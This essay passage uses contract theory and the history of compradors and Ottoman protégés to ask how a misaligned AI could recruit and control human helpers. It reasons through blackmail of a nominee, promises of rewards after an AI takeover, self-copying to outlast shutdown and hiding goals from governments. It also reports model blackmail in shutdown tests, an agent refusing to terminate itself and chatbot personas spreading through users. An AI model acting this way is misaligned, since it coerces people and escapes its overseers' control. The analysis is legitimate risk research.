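A simple model of pay explains why these guarantees look strange. Suppose a firm pays its intermediary a fixed sum plus a share of his output, where output depends partly on his effort and partly on luck. A larger share makes him work harder, but it also makes his income less predictable, and a person who dislikes risk wants extra pay in return. The share that best balances the two is

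β = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

- β is the intermediary's share of each extra dollar of output, between 0 and 1.
- r is his risk aversion, which measures how much he dislikes an uncertain income.
- c is the cost of effort. A higher c means that each extra hour of work wears him out faster.
- σ² is the noise, or the variance of the part of output that he cannot control.

To derive the formula, suppose effort e costs him c·e²/2. He works until the last unit of effort costs as much as it earns him, which gives e = β/c. The uncertainty in his pay costs him r·β²·σ²/2, which the firm must make up through the fixed sum. The total gain is therefore β/c − β²/(2c) − r·β²·σ²/2, and the β above maximizes it.

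In an invented example, output is measured in thousands of dollars a month, r = 2 and c = 0.5. If luck typically moves output by $1,000 a month, σ² is 1 and the intermediary's best share of output is a half. If luck moves it by $2,000, σ² is 4 and the best share falls to a fifth. An intermediary who did not mind risk (r = 0) should keep everything above a fixed fee paid to the firm, which amounts to buying the business.

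A comprador's guarantee did nearly the opposite of what this formula recommends. It put almost all of a loss on one man who had no control over the price of yarn and was usually poorer than the firm. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Guarantees and Private Trade*, argue that a crucial condition for his accepting it was that the firm let him trade for himself within his own network of local relationships. They reject the older view that private trade was a basic defect of the comprador system, and argue that foreign merchants chose to tolerate it because it helped them deal with the risk that Chinese merchants would not pay.

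Private trade could have helped. A comprador who bought and sold with the same dealers on his own account would learn which of them paid on time. Dealers who valued his business would have a reason to pay the foreign firm too, and his own profits could absorb an occasional bad debt. If the firm had banned private trade, it would have had to pay him much more to accept the same guarantee, or do without one.

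Yang and Liu build this idea into a multitask model, which describes people who divide their effort between several jobs. Idiosyncratic risk affects a single case, such as one dealer who gambles away his capital. Other risk, such as a crash in the yarn market, hits everyone together. In the model, the comprador should get more freedom to trade for himself when idiosyncratic risk makes up more of the total. When it dominates, higher risk may even go with stronger incentives, whereas in the simpler formula above, more noise always means a smaller share.

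Their evidence is a case study of the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank, whose early history fits the first part of the argument. The bank made short-term loans, known as chop loans, to small Chinese banks, and its comprador guaranteed the borrowers. Lo Pak-sheung owned a Chinese bank, so he was well placed to know which borrowers were sound. The case is weaker support for the model's main prediction. Showing that freedom varied with the type of risk would require comparing contracts across firms, or following one firm as its risks changed.

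The contracts that banned private trade also need explaining, since a firm that understood the value of that trade should not have wanted to forbid it. The bans may have been a bargaining tool. If a comprador needed the firm's consent to trade privately, the firm could grant it to one whose guarantee it wanted and refuse it to one it distrusted.

The Lo family's history also shows how private trade could hurt the bank. The son's speculation ruined the guarantor himself, which knowledge of local borrowers could not prevent. A comprador's wealth was invested in the same markets as his customers', so his guarantee lost value just when many dealers were failing and the firm needed it. Yang and Liu's distinction is consistent with this, because a comprador's connections could help a firm collect from one bad dealer but could hardly stop a crash.

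### What keeps an intermediary honest

Paying for effort is a separate matter from preventing theft, for which there is a second simple result. An intermediary who cares only about money stays honest if

G ≤ p(B + R)

- G is the gain from cheating.
- p is the chance of being caught.
- B is the deposit, or anything else he forfeits if caught.
- R is the future earnings he would lose with the job.

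The left side is what he takes by cheating, and the right side is what he can expect to lose. Suppose, as an invented example, that he could take $10,000 and would keep it even if caught. If the firm would catch him one time in four (p = 0.25), B + R must be at least $40,000 to keep him honest. If it would catch him four times in five (p = 0.8), $12,500 is enough. If he had to return the money when caught, the required amounts would fall to $30,000 and $2,500, so recovering it reduces the required amount by a larger proportion when detection is likely.

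At p = 0.25, Wong Kong's $5,000 surety would by itself deter thefts of up to $1,250, which is useful against petty theft but tiny compared with a bank's reserves. A surety also deters the comprador less than his own deposit would, because the money belongs to someone else. It works only to the extent that the guarantor can make him suffer for the loss, perhaps through his family or people from his home district.

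The formula also helps explain why Lo Hok Pung ran. The bank was certain to notice a missing comprador, so p was 1. But his speculations had failed and he saw no honest way out, so he probably expected to lose his position whatever he did. With R close to zero, only a pledge of about a million dollars could have deterred him. Future earnings give an intermediary good reason to be honest while business is going well, but not when he is desperate. A firm that relies on them needs to know about its intermediary's private debts, which a foreign bank found hardest to learn about.

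British-American Tobacco and the Kailan mines later changed the arrangement by forming joint companies with Chinese merchants. Cox and Chan found that these companies let the foreign side supervise the business much more effectively than it could supervise a man who was half employee and half independent merchant.

### An employer that reads every message

An AI system in the firm's place could monitor its intermediaries much more closely. Suppose ten people work for it and each writes 200 messages a day of about 50 words. A person would need nearly seven hours to read those 100,000 words at 250 words a minute. Software can read them within minutes, in any language the staff use, for a small fraction of a day's wage. If it also has the bank records, it can match every invoice to a payment on the same day. Swire's inspectors, by comparison, aimed to see each sugar agent three times a year.

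For work done on a computer, this raises p, so the AI needs much less leverage over its helper. Suppose the AI holds no deposit and pays $500 a month more than the helper could earn elsewhere. The table shows how long the helper would have to expect the job to last for a $10,000 theft not to be worthwhile. The numbers are again invented.

| Chance of being caught (p) | B + R needed | Months of extra pay needed |
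|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $40,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | 40 |
| 0.8 | $12,500 | 25 |

The difference between 80 months and 25 matters because few people would count on almost seven years of work from an anonymous employer.

Watching many people also makes it easier to separate effort from luck. If all fifty couriers in a city are late on a snowy day, the AI can conclude that the snow was to blame, but if only one is late, it has better grounds for complaint. In the earlier example, where σ² was 4, suppose that 3 of the 4 came from things that affected everyone, such as the weather. Comparing the couriers removes that part and leaves σ² at 1, so the best share rises from a fifth to a half. A foreign firm with a single comprador had nobody to compare him with. An AI with many helpers can also absorb the bad luck of any one of them, so it could pay a fixed wage and dismiss people whose effort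 it sees slipping.

However, a monitor can see a problem and still fail to act on it. Luna, for example, lost track of its own rule on lateness until Andon Labs stepped in. In the formula, p is the chance that cheating leads to a loss for the cheat, so p is close to zero if the monitor notices everything but forgets it.

The helper can also hide the dishonest part of a deal from the AI. Suppose he calls a supplier on his own phone and they agree on a bill of $1,100 for goods worth $1,000, with $50 going back to him. The AI receives a genuine invoice that matches the payment. It would probably catch the overcharge on standard goods, because it can compare prices from dozens of sellers in seconds. It would have more trouble with a roof repair, because every job is different and the honest price might be anywhere between $800 and $1,500. Squeeze would persist where there are no published prices,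 which is also where a helper's local knowledge is most useful.

Close monitoring of one part of a job can also lead to worse work on the rest. A packer whose pay depends on the number of boxes sent has a reason to pack quickly and carelessly. If the AI can count the boxes but cannot see the padding, tying more of the pay to the count could increase breakages. The AI would often do better to pay a flat rate and wait for customers' complaints, even though these arrive late and do not always identify the packer.

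### Proof of physical work, and escrow

An AI system can check a physical task only through the proof it receives. It can request photographs, a location record, a receipt or the signature of whoever took delivery, each of which makes lying harder. But a photograph of a locked door does not show whether the tasker locked it or found it locked. Image generators also make false photographs easier to produce, so photographs may become less reliable as proof.

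One remedy is to pay a second person to check the work. Suppose a job pays $25 and faking it would save the tasker $15 worth of time and travel. The platform holds the fee in escrow, as RentAHuman does, and the AI withholds it from anyone it catches. The fee works as a small deposit, so in the formula G is 15 and B is 25. If the tasker never expects to work for this customer again, R is zero, and the AI has to catch 60 per cent of fakes to cancel the gain from faking, since 0.6 × 25 = 15. If only a second visit can reveal a fake and each visit also costs $25, checking 60 per cent of jobs adds an average of $15 to the cost of each job.

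Repeat work costs less to monitor. If the AI checked a quarter of the jobs, checking would add an average of $6.25 per job, and the tasker would stay honest as long as future jobs were worth at least $35 to him. An AI system would have good reason to keep using the same people, although a regular helper learns more about what the system is doing. It would also have to pick checkers who do not know the tasker, because two friends could agree to stay at home and both report the job as done.

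Escrow lets the AI and the person it hires see that the money exists and that neither can take it alone. Without it, either the AI pays first and the person may never turn up, or the person works first and may never be paid.

Escrow does not settle whether the job was done properly. Somebody has to decide when to release the money, and the platform's staff would be looking at the same photographs as the AI. Escrow also does not cover harm greater than the fee. If the AI asks a courier to carry a $10,000 instrument across town, he can steal something worth 400 times the $25 in escrow. Even at p = 0.8, he would need to have $12,500 at stake to be deterred. Escrow also gives no protection against a helper who does the job perfectly but copies the documents on the way.

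The foreign firm protected itself against such a risk by taking a large deposit. An AI system could ask for one, but because it has no legal capacity, it could not sue a helper for a promised deposit or for losses beyond what it already held. The helper would also be at risk. When Chan Ut Chiu thought he had met his obligations, he counterclaimed for his $55,000, and a court at first ordered the firm to repay it. But someone who handed $55,000 to an AI with no owner would have nobody to sue, so few sensible people would do it.

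A deposit locked in a program on a blockchain would avoid the courts, since the program releases the money to one side or the other under fixed rules. This works well if the rules depend on something a computer can verify, such as the arrival of a payment. To confirm that a parcel had arrived, the program would still need a report from a trusted person, who could lie or take a bribe.

A cheaper approach is to reduce G. If an AI system holds no deposit, p is 0.8 and the helper values his future work at $5,000, the system can trust him with up to $4,000 at a time. It could send goods and money in batches below that limit and release each batch after checking the one before. Firms that sent silver and opium inland could hardly do this, because every journey took weeks. An AI can issue instructions and small payments all day at almost no cost.

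The bank account in a nominee's name cannot be divided so easily. Marta controls the plant shop's whole $60,000 from the day it arrives, and her fee over the two-year lease is only $24,000. Ignoring the rent she would still owe, the AI would have to offer her five years of future fees to match what she could take by emptying the account. Perfect monitoring would not change this, because the AI would notice the transfer within seconds but could not reverse it. It could keep less money in the account, spread it across several nominees, or give Marta some reason to stay other than her fee.

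## Protection, threats and attachment as reasons to serve

Protection from the law could give Marta such a reason. Ottoman merchants paid their patrons for it. A Dutch berat cost 2,500 kuruş in 1759, almost eighteen years' income for an unskilled worker in Istanbul. By 1803 the price was 4,500 kuruş, or about thirty-two years' income. One payment covered the merchant and his sons for as long as he held the nominal post of dragoman, and he lost the money if he lost the post. The berat therefore tied him to the embassy much as a deposit tied a comprador to his firm.

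### What Ottoman protection was worth

Artunç found that French berats cost more than British ones. The Porte allotted France more berats than Britain, which should have lowered the French price. Buyers probably paid more because the French embassy was better able to help them. Its ambassador had more influence with the Porte than the British one. France had helped the Ottomans recover Belgrade by mediating the peace of 1739, and the next year the Porte gave it the most extensive privileges any foreign power had received. Some buyers may also have preferred French law, but consular courts seldom applied any country's national law.

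In December 1766 the sultan's government warned the consuls in Izmir to stop taking Ottoman subjects under their protection. The Dutch consul, Daniel Jean de Hochepied, sent his dragomans and his chancellor to the Ottoman judge with a list of the Dutch trading community. He demanded that nobody on it be arrested or have to pay the poll tax, and offered to pay the tax himself if the Ottomans insisted. He also asked his ambassador in Istanbul to obtain official papers for three Ottoman employees who had none. The consul could not overrule the judge, but the Ottoman government did not carry out its threat.

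European writers of the time claimed that a berat cancelled the sultan's authority over its holder, and many historians believed them. In their reviews of van den Boogert's *The Capitulations and the Ottoman Legal System*, Cassano (2024) and Gautier (2008) explain how his cases undermine this claim. Foreigners could settle many disputes among themselves, but Ottoman officials readily applied local law once an Ottoman subject was involved. The Porte could also reduce the number of protégés. In 1758 it ordered its officials not to reissue berats that fell vacant, which affected 41 of the 218 in circulation.

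Protection did not prevent long legal disputes, either. The estate of Dimitri Dallal, a Dutch dragoman in Aleppo, took 25 years to settle because of his debts and a quarrel among his heirs. Gautier adds that ambassadors sometimes thought it unwise to raise a dispute with the Porte. A protégé with a good case could therefore get no help if his ambassador was saving influence for something else.

The protectors became more powerful in the nineteenth century. After an Ottoman order of 1806 against berats, the European powers signed treaties promising to stop selling them. Their consuls instead issued letters of protection, which needed no Ottoman approval. *The Demand for Extraterritoriality* (Artunç and Saleh, 2023) describes the result in Egypt, an autonomous part of the empire where more than fifteen consular courts operated. A European who lost a case in his own consul's court could appeal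 to judges in Aix, Ancona or Athens, depending on his nationality, and few Egyptians could afford to pursue the case there.

Even a powerful company could lose under these rules. When the Suez Canal Company tried to take legal action against an organisation on its property in Port Said, the organisation kept replacing its representative with someone of another nationality. Each change moved the case to a different consulate, and the company eventually gave up.

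The Ottoman government could not end this on its own. In 1863 it passed a law that stopped recognising the protégés' mixed status, and when that failed, it tried a nationality law in 1869. The confusion in Egypt lasted until 1875, when the Egyptian government set up the Mixed Courts after negotiating with the European powers. The state had cancelled individual berats in the eighteenth century, but it now needed the protectors' consent to reform its own courts.

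Even so, most people who could have sought protection did not. Artunç and Saleh counted only 600 to 1,000 protégés in the Egyptian censuses of 1848 and 1868, although earlier writers had claimed more than 320,000 for the whole empire. Protégés made up 7 per cent of local non-Muslims in Cairo and Alexandria in 1848 and 8 per cent in 1868. If European law had been much better for business, far more merchants would presumably have wanted it.

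People who worked or lived among Europeans were the most likely to have protection. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical difference between people in the sample) in the share of Europeans in a man's occupation doubled his chance of being a protégé, and the same rise in their share among his neighbours increased it by 75 per cent. Artunç and Saleh conclude that people wanted certainty about which court would hear a dispute. An Egyptian who became a French protégé could promise a French partner that French law would govern their contract, so the partner had less to fear from a sudden change of court.

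The censuses do not record contracts, so the evidence is indirect. Men with European neighbours may just have known which consul to ask. The paper also finds no support for the idea that protégés in Egypt feared their property would be seized, a fear the Porte had named in 1802. Both accounts could be right, because the Porte was describing Ottoman merchants half a century earlier.

### Who could protect a helper in 2026

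An AI system has no consul, ambassador or court. People who work for it might receive some protection, but mostly from someone else.

| Form of protection | Who provides it | What it covers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity, a promise to bear another's legal losses | An AI company | Mainly copyright claims against its business customers | Exists |
| Liability shield | A legislature | An owner's savings, against the company's debts | Exists for ordinary companies; only proposed for companies run by AI |
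| Lawyers, bail and support for the family | The AI, through people who hold money for it | Whatever the money can buy | Possible, but no known case |
| A place in a future that the AI controls | The AI, if it gains power | Whatever it promises | Only a promise |

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic promise to defend and indemnify business customers who face copyright claims over what a model produces. This reverses the comprador's arrangement, in which the comprador guaranteed the foreign firm against loss. The promise is worth something because the company has money and a customer can sue it. But such terms usually exclude deliberate misuse, and no contract can transfer a prison sentence to someone else. An indemnity also gives people a reason to stay with the company. It would not protect someone who helped a misaligned model against the company's wishes, since the company would be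 among the victims.

**Liability shields.** Neither an LLC nor the company form in Delaware's draft would protect Marta from prosecution for something she knowingly did. California, by contrast, has ruled out the defence that the AI acted on its own. The Future of Life Institute fears that legal personhood would let a firm hand its riskiest decisions to an AI entity and leave that entity to fail. This would shield the firm, but the person who carried out the AI's instructions could still face charges.

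**Help from the AI itself.** An AI system could draft Marta's defence overnight, find precedents her lawyer had missed and pay the lawyer's bill. Criminal organisations already keep members loyal by paying for lawyers and supporting prisoners' families, which takes money and patience but no legal rights. This is the most plausible protection a misaligned AI could offer. But the AI's $60,000 is in Marta's account, which the police would probably freeze when they arrested her. The AI would then need a second nominee to pay her bail, and the payment would lead the police to him. An AI with many helpers could keep a common fund, but everyone who made payments from it would take the same risk.

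**A place in the AI's future.** An AI might promise a helper wealth, safety or influence after it took power. It could keep the promise only if it won, and even a helper who expected it to win would have to decide whether to believe it. A merchant in Izmir could see French ships in the harbour before he paid for a French berat. An AI starting an attempt to take power could not show its strength this way, and that is when it would most need help. If it later seemed likely to win, the promise would attract many more people, including some who disliked the AI but did not want to be on the losing side.

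A government could come closest to the embassy's role. If it ran or sheltered an AI system, it could refuse to extradite the system's helpers, pardon them or decline to prosecute them. Like a protégé's patron, and unlike an AI system, it would have courts, police and diplomats. But the helpers' safety would depend on that government, which could hand them over if it came to want something else more. A misaligned AI would have to hide its goals from the government as well, or persuade it that the two shared an enemy.

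### Threats

A patron who can protect someone from harm can usually also threaten to let it happen. An Ottoman merchant who lost consular protection was exposed to his own government again, and he also lost what he had paid for his berat, the certificate of protected status.

An AI system that manages someone's messages and accounts may learn secrets that the person would pay to keep quiet. In the rule for honesty (G ≤ p(B + R)), the harm from exposing such a secret counts towards B, the amount a helper loses if caught cheating. An AI watching the plant shop's account would be sure to see Marta empty it, but her fees over the whole lease are $36,000 less than what she could take. Suppose she has also hidden income from the tax office, and exposure would cost her $36,000 in tax and penalties. The threat of exposure would make up the difference, and the AI would not have had to ask her for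 a deposit.

The threat is also fairly credible. The AI would lose its nominee and its lease if it exposed Marta while she was still running the shop, but once she has taken the money, it has nothing more to lose by exposing her. The weakness of the threat is that the AI would still know her secret after she met a demand. Marta could expect it to demand more, and might prefer to settle with the tax office once and be free of the threat. Threats would also make her resentful, and she would still control the account.

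In 2025 Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models in fictional office scenarios, and many of them threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported that its newer Claude models no longer do this in that test.

### Affection and belief

Some people have worked or campaigned for AI systems without being paid, protected or threatened. Compradors are a poor comparison for them, because even a comprador who liked his employer worked for the money.

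In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm, but so many people complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute describes the "Save 4o" campaign of early 2026, in which some people argued that replacing the model was cruel and violated its rights. OpenAI said 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people, though far fewer would have campaigned.

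There is no good evidence that GPT-4o started or directed the campaign. OpenAI had trained it to be pleasant to talk to, and people who had come to rely on it objected when it was removed. Their complaints in August kept the model available for about six more months before OpenAI retired it. A system that did want to stay in use could benefit from the same affection without asking for help.

More than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet after Anthropic withdrew it. The funeral was also a social event, so attendance is weak evidence of what they would have risked for the model.

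**Messages carried for AI personas.** *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes characters that emerge in long conversations with chatbots and persuade their users to do things that promote certain interests, including bringing out more such characters elsewhere. Lopez calls them "Spiral Personas" because spirals recur in what they write. Their users post texts known as seeds and spores, which are meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chat. Lopez thinks many of the cases are harmless and psychosis is an exception, but that most are parasitic.

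CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which covers the same personas, reports that the AI seems to have written most of the text in posts signed jointly by a user and a persona. Users also pasted the AI's replies into discussions with other accounts so that two AIs could talk to each other through the users. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one Reddit user commented. In about 30 per cent of cases, the persona went on to organise a project.

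These users come closer than the GPT-4o campaigners to being intermediaries, because they carry a chatbot's messages to places it could not reach by itself. The 30 per cent figure, however, is a share of only the cases that came to light through public posts, which may be a small and unusual part of the whole. Someone who already posts on a chatbot's behalf is more likely to take on a project than someone who keeps the conversation private.

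Critics of Lopez's post doubted that the personas had planted new beliefs in anyone. Some users may have already thought they had a special mission, and a chatbot that agreed with everything would have encouraged them. Others may have enjoyed the texts as a kind of art or shared fiction. On either account, much of the motive comes from the user.

The word "parasitic" also suggests more purpose than the evidence requires. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, examines what the science of parasites would predict about these personas, and acknowledges important differences between personas and parasites. One similarity is that neither needs a plan to spread. A text that moves its readers to repost it will spread more than one that doesn't, whatever process produced it. If every 100 people who post a seed lead 80 others to do the same, the first 100 would bring the total to about 500 before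 the chain died out. If they led 120 others, the chain would keep growing until it ran out of susceptible people. No persona would have to intend either result, and a company could turn the second into the first by making its chatbot respond less readily to the seeds.

The Future of Life Institute, which opposes legal personhood for AI, names three campaigners for AI rights on the other side of the debate: the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR), the Sentience Institute and the AI Rights Institute. The Sentience Institute argues that legal rights improved the lives of groups that had lacked them and would probably do the same for other beings able to suffer. It dates from 2017, several years before ChatGPT, so its founders cannot have got the idea from a modern chatbot.

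UFAIR is a harder case. It has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that three humans and seven AIs led the group, and that it grew out of conversations in which a GPT-4o chatbot seemed to encourage its creation and chose its name. The chatbot therefore helped start the group, but a group with three human leaders is very small. Its founder also had to find the idea persuasive, register an organisation and speak to journalists, and could have ended the conversations at any time.

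These people probably act on their own convictions. Whether an AI system could suffer is an open question, and someone who thinks it might has an ordinary moral reason to speak up. People campaign for whales and hens without taking instructions from them. Calling such campaigners servants of AI would also make it easy to avoid answering their arguments.

That reading fits the Sentience Institute very well and the spiral posts less well. Animals do not write their advocates' arguments, whereas a chatbot can give a person both the conviction and the words for it, over hundreds of hours, while adjusting to whatever that person responds to. The person's belief may be sincere and still owe a great deal to the system that benefits from it. It would help to know whether the person held the view before the conversations began, and whether they ever refuse the chatbot something or publicly disagree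 with it. The published accounts seldom settle either point.

Sincere supporters would appeal to a misaligned AI partly because they need no wages. Stealing from a system they care about would also trouble their conscience, which would partly replace a deposit as a safeguard against theft. They might also win legal changes that the AI could use later, even if it never contacted them.

They would be much less useful for secret work. Campaigners want attention, and a user who signs posts with a spiral and a chatbot's name would be a poor choice to hold a discreet bank account. Believing that an AI deserves rights does not commit someone to lying to a bank for it, and such a person may also have strong views about honesty. Their affection is also for a particular character, which a developer can change overnight. Anyone else with access to the same model could imitate that character, so a devoted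 helper would have trouble knowing whether an instruction came from the system he loved or from a swindler.

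## Leaving, cheating and reporting

A helper who cannot tell which AI system is giving the orders also cannot tell who will keep that system's promises. Compradors and protégés could leave or cheat their patrons, but they usually knew who their patrons were.

A comprador with good customers could move to another firm or set up for himself. Tong King-sing left Jardine, Matheson in 1873 to run the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, whose ships competed with the foreign lines. A comprador could also stay and live off squeeze, or abscond as Lo Hok Pung did. The firm could replace him but risked losing his customers. It could sue him in Hong Kong, or ask its consul to press a claim before Chinese officials in the treaty ports. These remedies worked only if he had property within reach, so firms wanted security before he started.

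A protégé could buy a berat from a rival embassy, and some merchants held several. He could also turn to the Ottoman judge or give up his protected status. If he left, the embassy kept what he had paid for the old berat. But the embassy had more berats to sell, and it would have struggled to find buyers if it had abandoned its protégés. Because the embassy remained when ambassadors changed, a merchant had some reason to expect the next ambassador to protect him too.

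### A principal that may not last

An AI system has less continuity than an embassy. Its developer can shut it down, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and the system may be able to copy itself. Suppose the AI behind the plant shop promises Marta a $10,000 bonus if she stays for a year. If it goes offline permanently in the sixth month, she has no estate to claim against, as she would if a firm went bankrupt. If someone retrains it, a system with the same name may answer her messages but have goals that give it no reason to pay her. A copy made before the promise will have no record of it unless the copies share notes.

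A harmless version of this has already happened. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The agent kept its name, so a customer with a promise from the first Claudius would have had to ask a different model to honour it.

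This uncertainty also makes theft more attractive. In the earlier example, a helper with an 80 per cent chance of being caught had to expect at least 25 more months of work to gain more from honesty than from theft. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the system will disappear, he can expect only 19 more months on average (0.95/0.05), even if he never wants to leave, so he gains more by stealing now. If the monthly risk is 1 per cent, he can expect 99 more months and gains more by staying honest.

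An AI could reduce the risk by running copies in several places with shared records, so that one copy could keep paying if another was lost. The helper could not inspect this arrangement and could only check whether past payments had arrived on time, which would be little help in predicting a shutdown the following week.

Reporting the principal is also a more powerful step than it was in the treaty ports. A comprador who denounced his firm to a Qing official might have embarrassed it, but the official could not destroy it. Marta's report could lead the police to the AI's servers, or lead a cloud company to close the AI's account. If no copy survived, nobody would be left to take revenge on her. The main deterrent would be her own complicity, because she would have to explain what she had been doing with the bank account. A promise of immunity would remove much of that deterrent.

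### Customers and staff of AI-run shops

The best evidence on how people treat an AI principal comes from small businesses in which cheating was easy and had almost no consequences for the cheat. In the first phase of Project Vend, the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to Claudius, the AI running the shop, on Slack. They talked it into many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also offered staff 25 per cent off, although about 99 per cent of its customers were staff. When an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

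The steepest fall in the shop's value came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It also missed a profit on its own when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius was no better at judging the people who worked for it. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves, and Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent colleague of theirs named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find other restockers. A comprador could lose his post because a partner believed a false rumour started by someone else, whereas Claudius made up the conversation itself.

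In the second phase Anthropic gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic also made a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused over a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

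During a vote on a name for the shop's chief executive, an employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The proposed name then became "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual head of the business. The people running the experiment had to step in, which nobody would do for a misaligned AI.

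Reporters at the Wall Street Journal went further when they were given the shop for three weeks. According to a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". The newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, but *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) reported that the shop ended more than $1,000 in the red.

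These people were testing the system and enjoying themselves, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how many others would rob an AI employer for money. Anthropic's staff eventually grew tired of asking for bargains. The company attributes many of the concessions to the model's training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. A misaligned AI with a strong interest in money might concede much less.

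Later systems may already be harder to fool. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick a buying agent called Vendo. Vendo rejected a letter that one of them had forged on hotel notepaper and that named senior Fortune staff. It also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That refusal protects a business against a prankster, but it is alarming if the person asking has the authority to stop the system. Vendo's own mistakes caused more trouble than the journalists did, since it lost track of several orders and bought everything in a rush the night before the event.

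**Slack at work.** Employees have more to lose than customers, and the published complaints about Andon Market's employees concern lateness, not theft. One employee told Pirate Wires (*The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others found the arrangement "nauseating and disgusting". Both reactions could lead people to leave or do less work.

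The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that after Luna, the AI manager built by Andon Labs, belatedly dismissed a worker for the first time, the company wrote that "we weren’t sure that current AI models would make this decision". The staff probably had little fear of dismissal either.

The businesses lost more than people tricked out of Claudius, but most of the money went on ordinary costs. Andon Market lost $13,000 in roughly its first two weeks, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). It pays $7,500 a month in rent and wages of $22 to $24 an hour, and it closed for three days because Luna had mixed up the staff schedule. *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that Mona, in Stockholm, had taken about $5,700 in sales by May and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had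 gone on setting up. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days running the AI cost as much as the café took in, or more, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

The staff's dependence on the AI also lost it sales. Two doctors who visited Andon Market in June could not buy a mug because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that they then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. A comprador would have had the discretion to sell them the mugs. Giving the employee the same discretion would have fixed the problem but also let him pocket the money.

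### Bargains that a court would enforce

Staff and suppliers can rely on Andon Labs because it is a company, which can sue and be sued. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the same standing, because giving them the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury would make conflict between humans and AI less likely.

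They start from current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has reason to replace it and the system has reason to resist. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one does, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

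A peace treaty would not solve this, because no court could hold the winner of a war to it. Salib and Goldstein propose small trades instead, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. Without enforceable contracts, even a small trade fails. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for an honest exchange, so the seller never delivers and each side gets 1. If a court can make a cheat pay, both sides trade and each gets 3. After 1,667 such trades, each has earned just over 5,000, more than a successful attack would have brought.

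They reject a simple right not to be deleted for the same reason. Such a right benefits the AI only at its owner's expense, so the AI would expect people to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. Trade benefits both sides, so each has a reason to keep the system going.

However, the total depends on the trades continuing. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which values later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, because a developer might retrain the AI or a government might cancel its rights, the expected total is only 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001), and it never reaches 5,000 however long the parties mean to continue. The payoffs are illustrative, and larger gains from each trade would restore the result, but the impermanence that worries Marta weakens this argument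 too. Salib and Goldstein also accept that mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their final model, because neither side wants to be the only one that keeps the peace.

Rights could also help an AI become dangerous, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so rights would at worst postpone the conflict. They would make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people, and would deny it rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement. Their reply is convincing only if conflict without rights is as certain as it is in their model. If developers can control such systems by other means, the delay gives the AI time to grow stronger and benefits people little.

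Trade also protects people only while the AI needs something from them. The authors admit that very powerful systems might not, but they expect that point to be remote. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, sets out a condition for it. In this model, people and an AI that does not care about them divide a fixed stock of resources. Some division leaves both better off than they would be without each other only if

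θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help.
- x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human labour and institutions going.
- x_h is the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

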